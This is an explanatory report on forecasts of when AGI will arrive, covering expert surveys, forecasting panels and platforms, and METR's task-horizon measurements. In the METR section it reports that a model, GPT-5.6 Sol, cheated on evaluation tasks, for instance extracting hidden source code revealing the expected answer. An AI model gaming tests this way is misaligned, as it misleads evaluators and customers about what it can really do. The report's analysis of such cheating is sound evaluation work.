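AI Impacts put every question about dates in two forms and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents state how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they state how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI, because of a mistake in the first survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency). Answers to both forms are points on a curve of probability over time, and someone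 with settled beliefs would give points on the same curve in either form.

In the 2023 survey, forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed depending on how the question was worded. The median answer to the first form was a 50% chance within 20 years. The median answer to the second was only a 30% chance within 20 years, and 50% within 40. The fitted curves show the same difference, reaching 50% after 17 years (2040) for the first form and 34 years (2057) for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

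Neither wording is obviously better, and Grace and colleagues show the effect but don't explain it. A likely reason is that most researchers haven't already worked out how the probability rises over time, so they build an estimate from the numbers in the question. Only 7.6% of them said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Someone asked for the year when the chance reaches 50% has to accept that there is such a year, and then tends to pick one that isn't too far off to imagine. If they are instead given the year and asked for the probability, they can express doubt by entering a low number.

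To express the same doubt in the first form, respondents have to write something like "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. Very few seem to have done so. For a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers would produce a mean that large.

The effect makes any single date from these surveys doubtful, but the trend is less doubtful because every survey used both forms. In 2023, even the form that gives later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

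The 2023 survey also provided a third, indirect estimate of the date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. A researcher who had worked for ten years and thought the area had covered a third of the distance would have twenty years to go at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, which is near the directly stated date for HLMI, but it covers only the areas AI researchers work in and so leaves out most human labour.

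### Why does every occupation come so long after every task?

If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, researchers should consider full automation of labor (FAOL) at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by any given year. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but Adamczewski calculated that they gave FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051.

Differences between respondents don't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because AI Impacts chose the respondents for each question at random from the same sample, with 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Curve-fitting doesn't explain it either, because the gap is just as clear in the raw answers. The median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among respondents asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

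Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point to several differences between the questions. One, which probably explains little of the gap, is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed. Researchers who fear a great war, for example, would therefore give later dates for FAOL. But even if a disruption ruled out full automation entirely, researchers would have to consider one 60% likely to lower a 50% chance of full automation by about 2050 to 20% (0.4 × 50% = 20%), and few people think a disruption by then is that likely.

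The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen. So they reached the FAOL question with a specific job in mind that they expected to be very hard to automate. People who answered the HLMI question hadn't been asked these questions first, and may have overlooked the hardest tasks when they read "every task".

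The words "task" and "occupation" could also bring different things to mind. The survey's list of tasks includes assembling Lego and transcribing speech, while a surgeon's occupation includes handling emergencies, dealing with frightened relatives and taking responsibility for mistakes. Someone might believe that machines will soon do each thing a surgeon does and still doubt that they could do the whole job. If so, the gap exists because respondents don't take "every task" literally. AI Impacts could distinguish between the last two explanations fairly easily by dropping the preliminary questions for half the respondents and seeing how far the FAOL date moved.

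Each explanation favours a different date. If thinking of the hardest occupation leads respondents to give a later date, the FAOL date is arguably the more considered, since HLMI includes the hardest tasks too. But respondents might instead have focused on one difficult job and exaggerated how long it would take to automate, which would favour the HLMI date. The gap has narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56, which suggests that researchers are treating the questions more alike, though they still answer them very differently.

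Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions, using medians, and arrived at a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He did this partly because he found that other writers had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, which makes researchers look more confident of early success than they are. The combined figures correct that impression, but they are harder to defend as a forecast. If respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not their estimate for either one.

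### Doubts about present methods

In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question contained no date, so this figure is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, though sceptics often cite it as one. A researcher could think that present methods will fail but that somebody will find a better one by 2030, or that scaling will work but only after forty more years of cheaper chips.

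A small online survey from October 2026 shows that some researchers do combine such views. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. About 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, yet about 66% thought it already existed (22%) or expected it within two years (24%) or in three to five years (19%). These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have given both answers. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is a much lower standard than HLMI, so these dates don't contradict those in the AI Impacts surveys.

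### Who answers, and how much their answers are worth

Even in 2023, 85% of the researchers who received AI Impacts' invitation did not take part. That is normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis that put the expected response rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people at around 10%, and another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. Those who decline may hold different opinions from those who take part. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts offered each participant $50 and described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because the content annoyed them.

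Women still responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people with a first degree from Asia at 84% of it. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expect HLMI sooner than others do, so a perfectly representative survey would have produced a slightly earlier date. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts gets its names. If the people closest to the newest systems expect faster progress, this also makes the survey's dates too late.

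The survey may also be biased in the other direction, since people who work on AI safety are often keen to take part. AI Impacts argues that they are too few to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and those who had given the subject little thought gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole group. This is good evidence about the survey's answers on risk, but it doesn't test the forecast dates.

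Even a perfectly representative sample would only measure opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check how well their probabilities match events. Only half of the respondents in Adamczewski's combined analysis put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. With answers this far apart, most of them must be badly wrong, whatever happens. The average of many poor guesses can still be good if the errors are independent and cancel out, but researchers who read the same papers and watch the same product launches probably share many of their errors.

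The review also describes a suspected tendency among forecasters to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, though the data are limited. The AI Impacts surveys as a whole don't follow this pattern. Researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the expected wait fell by 27 years in only eight years. Only the last two forecasts are within the 15-to-25-year range, and it will take several more surveys to tell whether researchers have settled there.

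These surveys are therefore most useful for showing how opinion in the field has spread and shifted, but even for that purpose the latest one is out of date. Its respondents answered in December 2024, before any of the systems of 2025 or 2026 were released, and the HLMI date had come forward by five years in the previous fourteen months.

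## What do trained forecasters and forecasting platforms say?

AI Impacts polls a new sample of researchers each time, and being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tries to address both problems by questioning the same people every month and including some who have forecast other subjects accurately. In spring 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one, the median date for AGI was late 2032. The two groups define AGI differently, and nobody can yet check whether either is good at forecasting events this far off.

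### The institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes more than 330 experts from computer science, economics, policy and the AI industry. About a quarter of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. AI Impacts probably reaches too few of these companies' staff. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Some of them come from a geopolitical tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. About 1,400 members of the public also take part, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. Panellists give numerical forecasts with written reasons.

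Questioning the same people repeatedly shows who has changed their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that this may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These rises can't come from a change in who took part, as a rise between two AI Impacts surveys could. But they are small, and 74% of the panellists stayed within one point of their first answer.

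The AGI forecasts come from the same spring survey, which the institute ran from 20 April to 11 May and published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
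- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute measures the professionals by their performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people later get better at their jobs. (A footnote in the same publication summarizes the milestone more loosely but with a higher human standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.) The milestone doesn't require robots, and the system may cost more than a person. In both respects it is easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in AI Impacts' surveys. Yet the panel's date is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI in December 2024. The requirement to beat the 90th percentile in every occupation may explain part of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

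### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

The median expert's date of 2050 is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Without the assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Their unconditional median is somewhere around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between their figures for 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2047 is also about 40% without the assumption.

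These figures are approximate because they multiply two group medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of arriving by 2050. Their unconditional chances for 2050 are then 18%, 40% and 66.5%, and the median is 40%, which equals the product of the two group medians. But if the first two experts swap their conditional answers, the unconditional chances become 30%, 24% and 66.5%, and the median falls to 30%, although neither group median has changed. Experts who are surest of AGI probably tend to expect it soonest, which would keep the true figure near 40%, but confirming this would require their individual answers.

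### Predicting what other panellists will say

The panellists were forecasting what a majority of the panel would agree on, which is not quite the same as forecasting AGI. The institute uses this method because people may never agree on whether a particular system meets the definition, and a vote would settle the question. In 2025 the method led the institute to misreport one of its results.

The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", rather than "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer, independently develop new cures for cancer and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute wrongly reported the answers as showing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, spotted the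 error, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

An example much like titotal's shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 85% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is, and 20% to call it rapid if it isn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the probability-weighted average, 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35% of the panel. An expert with the same expectations of the panel who answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 5% likely.

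The panellists may also not have answered the question as written. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, later admitted that he had misread it. Bouchard separately objected that even the "slow" scenario has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, and that panellists offered nothing slower may come to think of fast progress as normal.

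The institute corrected the wording of its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel because researchers can score such forecasts in 2030 and learn who forecasts well. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the question separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what he expects his colleagues to say. But titotal thinks one question can't do that, since an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. Asking for both the panellist's own probability and a prediction about the panel would solve this. Karger also said the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, which titotal accepted as a fair point.

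The 2026 AGI question is less confusing because the institute asked for the probability that a majority of the panel would judge that AGI exists, rather than the share of the panel that would. But doubts about the panel's judgement still affect the answer. A panellist who answers 80%, and who thinks the majority will be right 90% of the time whether or not AGI exists, must believe the chance of AGI before 2100 is 87.5%, since 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. The institute also plans to run the panel only until 2028, so anyone forecasting its verdict in 2050 has to imagine that the panel still exists.

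### Metaculus

Metaculus asks about two versions of AGI, and both require a single system to pass every test. The question with the lower standard, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires the system to pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam and learn to play the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

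Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher standard. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and sound as well as text. It must also answer expert questions in many fields and solve hard programming problems. The blog Forecasting AI Futures notes that it must also be able to use robots to assemble a complicated model kit of a Ferrari racing car.

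According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast for general AI in 2020 was about fifty years away. By early 2025 the Metaculus forecast was April 2030, about five years away. It then moved later, to July 2032 in August 2025 and to 2033 by February 2026. The August forecast gave a 50% chance that the true date would fall between November 2027 and December 2041. The forecast barely moved after February. It was December 2032 in June 2026, and the site's list of questions showed October 2032 in late July.

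The date for weakly general AI has been slipping for longer. When a user of the prediction market Manifold created the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. By the end of August 2025 the median had moved to April 2027, and in late July 2026 Metaculus's list gave August 2028, sixteen months later still. AI did not get worse in those months, but the forecasters may have realised how awkward the criteria are, since an AI company has little commercial reason to prove that its best model can play Montezuma's Revenge.

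80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows AI closely, considers Metaculus's criteria for general AI both too strict and too lax. A system that could do most desk jobs might still fail the model car test, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI. But a system could also pass every test and be unable to do most remote jobs, because the criteria include no long projects or original science. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, which may make their dates too early.

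In 2025, other forecasters also moved their dates later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) followed individuals who had published at least two forecasts for roughly the same milestone, when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier during 2025. But everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, while Metaculus's forecast hardly changed.

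FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move their date earlier next month, they already have a reason to move it now. All the figures above predate November 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time* by Zvi Mowshowitz describes how many forecasters moved their dates earlier that month after a report by METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems.

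### Samotsvety and the prediction markets

Samotsvety, a small group of very successful forecasters, defined AGI differently, as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% of human ability who can consult experts. Before its January 2023 update, Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100. The update gave nearly the same chance, about 28%, for 2030 as the earlier forecast had for 2042, according to 80,000 Hours. The group warned that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part in the forecast.

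By contrast, 33 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave general AI, as Metaculus defines it, only a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. They made their forecasts before ChatGPT appeared and knew less about AI than Samotsvety's members did. People who have forecast accurately on other subjects evidently still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

Prediction markets on AGI are small, although they should in principle do better because traders who are wrong lose money. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses Metaculus's criteria and had only 23 traders in April 2026, all betting play money. Its expected date was 2036. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Metaculus's median of 2032 or 2033, because the expected date is an average, and a small chance of a date near 2100 makes it later. The older market on "weak AGI" had 268 traders, but it was to be settled by agreement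 among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms because he thought such experts were biased.

### Little reward for being right

Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the journalist Tim Harford (2026) points out that waiting is not much use when the prediction is human extinction. For AGI, the main difficulty is that the wait could be very long. Metaculus's question on general AI stays open until 24 December 2199 unless it is resolved sooner. If AGI arrived next year, it would disprove a forecast of 2090, but a forecaster who is right about 2090 will probably not live to see it confirmed.

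In a market, the wait for payment also lowers the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if AGI exists by then, and a trader in 2026 thinks this is 40% likely. Without the wait, the contract would be worth 40 cents to her. But if she can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar 24 years from now is worth about 31 cents today, so she should pay no more than 12 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would think traders gave AGI a 12% chance.

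Conditional contracts would be even less attractive. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that a market has to refund everyone's money if the condition fails, and on a question like the panel's, those refunds would come in 2100.

Organisers can avoid the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. Tetlock and his colleagues recommend this method, which they call "reciprocal scoring", in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Organisers can pay out as soon as all the forecasts are in, and forecasters have a reason to think hard about what other careful people will conclude. But if the whole group makes the same mistake, its members still get top scores. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters, which need no payment, now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But their distant forecasts are no easier to check, and when the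 institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions.

Short-range questions test forecasters' skill sooner, but that skill may not carry over to an event as distant and unfamiliar as AGI. The limited evidence suggests that forecasters have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the institute's own median expert has underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most. If forecasters are making the same mistake about AGI, the forecasts of 2047 and 2050 are too late.

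## What does the measured progress of recent systems imply?

The progress that forecasters underestimated can also be extrapolated directly. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every few months. If that continues, AI will be able to complete month-long programming tasks in 2027 or 2028. But in October 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that work through a task step by step with software tools) failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research.

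### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon, its measure of the length of task that AI can complete, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and describes its current procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt affects less.
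2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. The tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at every task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

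where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. If b is 1, the chance reaches 80% at a quarter of h, since 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. A flatter curve, with a smaller b, puts the 80% horizon even further below the 50% one.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can run. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

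### The trend so far

METR (2026) recalculated its figures in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table's first five rows come from that update, though in March METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
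|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

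The horizon's doubling time depends on where the trend begins. METR's January figures give 196 days for models since 2019 (which METR rounds to seven months), 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks. The old set gave 165 days for the period since 2023, instead of 131. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every four and a half months.

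### Extending it to months and years

The current task horizon of 16 hours would have to double about 3.4 times (log₂(167/16)) to reach a working month of 167 hours, and about 7 times (log₂(2,000/16)) to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

The starting point is lower for 80% success. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The table counts from March 2026 for both success rates.

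| Task and success rate | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | 3.4 | 14 months: mid-2027 | 24 months: early 2028 |
| Working year, 50% | 7.0 | 28 months: mid-2028 | 49 months: spring 2030 |
| Working month, 80% | 5.4 | 22 months: early 2028 | 38 months: spring 2029 |
| Working year, 80% | 9.0 | 36 months: early 2029 | 63 months: mid-2031 |

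METR projected in 2025 that AI would become able to complete half of month-long tasks sometime between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). The newer data make both ends of that range earlier, the later one by nearly three years.

### How much weight the trend can bear

Very little evidence supports the top of the scale. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. Its interval of 5 to 66 hours covers almost four doublings, which at four months each makes the trend's current position uncertain by fifteen months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical accident.

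The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when few or no people finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times share a systematic error. At four months a doubling, such an error would shift every date in the table by about five months, which is tolerable for a forecast that runs to 2030. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, a bias that remains untested.

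Cheating has become a larger problem than either of these. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The lower figure is surely closer to what a customer wants to know, but it may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

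METR's tasks are also much tidier than most work. Each comes with full instructions and a clear test of success, whereas an employee often has to find out what needs doing and persuade other people to help. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results fall substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other activities, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similarly exponential but the horizons were very different, and METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

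In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is ordinary work for a METR researcher, so these failures matter more for a forecast of AGI than another doubling in programming would.

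Even a perfect measurement would not establish which horizon amounts to AGI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But Kokotajlo is unsure what horizon even the automated coder would require. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study gave little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Horizons have doubled faster since then, which has weakened the evidence against those forecasts. The main point still holds, because a system could succeed at half of the programming tasks that take a person a year and still be unable to do most other desk jobs.

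### Other benchmarks

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that is adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty and does not depend on one set of tasks. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. A Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts recent growth in the best score at 14 points a year by Epoch's estimate and 16.4 by OpenAI's internal version of the index.

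Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's recent trend, but partly because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. Epoch AI also found that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct ones. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

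Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch's collection of mathematics problems, show how fast AI can improve in such a field. The best AI solved about 5% of the 50 problems in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. The second score is for a revised set of 43 problems, in which Epoch had corrected many errors, but those changes can't plausibly explain such a large rise.

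Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in six months. The benchmark measures how efficiently an AI learns to solve abstract puzzle environments it hasn't seen before. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, but only with a "harness", the software that connects a model to a test, that used features OpenAI had designed. On the foundation's neutral harness it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The neutral score is the fair one for comparing companies, and it is still a very large gain. But the foundation says that mastering the benchmark doesn't prove AGI, because its puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

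### Why the same systems look weaker at real work

OpenAI also tracks how often its agents complete research tasks for its staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, between March and October 2026 success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

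Naam estimates that AI's 80% horizon, the length of task it can handle with 80% success, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure accounts for tasks that researchers described badly or that nobody could have solved. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data and Epoch's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

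But OpenAI's figures look quite different at 50% success. Fitting a curve of METR's type to each month's two success rates, with three and six hours as rough midpoints, gives a 50% horizon that rises from just under an hour in March to more than two hours in October. It doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 17. Two points a month are too few for precise values, especially at 80%, but the pattern fits Naam's finding. The curve became flatter because the agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

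Part of the remaining gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Naam notes that a specialist may do one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people whose times set its length. OpenAI's researchers are specialists in their own work, so a task that takes one of them two hours might take a newcomer twenty. A 50% horizon of twenty hours would be close to what METR measured in early 2026. Researchers may also give better agents harder assignments, which would hold the success rate down while the agents improved.

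Dependability matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to adopt an agent. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about the same, since 0.91⁵ is roughly 62%. About one in eleven of its answers would be wrong, and a firm that couldn't tell which ones would have to check them all.

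Finished output also grows more slowly than the share of tasks that AI can do. If agents instantly completed 46% of a team's work and people did the rest at their usual speed, the team would finish in 54% of the time, so its output could rise by at most 85% (1/0.54 = 1.85). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If checking and correction took another 20% of the original time, the gain would shrink to 35%.

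METR measured finished output directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 the contestants, most of them volunteers, have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models the contest's already highly optimised code and up to $10,000 each to improve it, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The two best were GPT-5.5, which made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1%. The models improved code that experts had already worked on for two years, but their gains are tiny compared with the jump on ARC-AGI-3. Newer models have come out since that test, and Anthropic's have lately improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own index, as Infobae's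 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

The resulting delay depends on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work stays constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or twenty months at four months each. It would move month-long tasks at 80% success from early 2028 to autumn 2029, still well before most of the dates that surveys and forecasting panels give for AGI. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, no fixed delay can correct for it, and METR's trend cannot be used to date dependable work on real projects.

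## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and what dates follow?

Extending METR's trend, or any other, also assumes that progress continues at its past pace. If AI took over part of AI research, the pace could rise, and every later milestone would come sooner. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the old pace. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the speed stays constant, the wait is about six years (10/1.7 = 5.9). If the speed starts at 1.7 times the old pace and doubles every year, the wait is less than two and a half years.

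In November 2026 METR published evidence that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving them about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Within days the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. But METR's evidence covers only one company and about one year, and Anthropic kept most of it from the public.

### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

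Better AI can do more research, and more research produces better AI. What works against this loop is that researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Economists often describe both effects with one equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A gets twice as much work out of the same chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then A grows at the rate

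g = c × L^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The constant c stands for everything else, including the computing power available for experiments.

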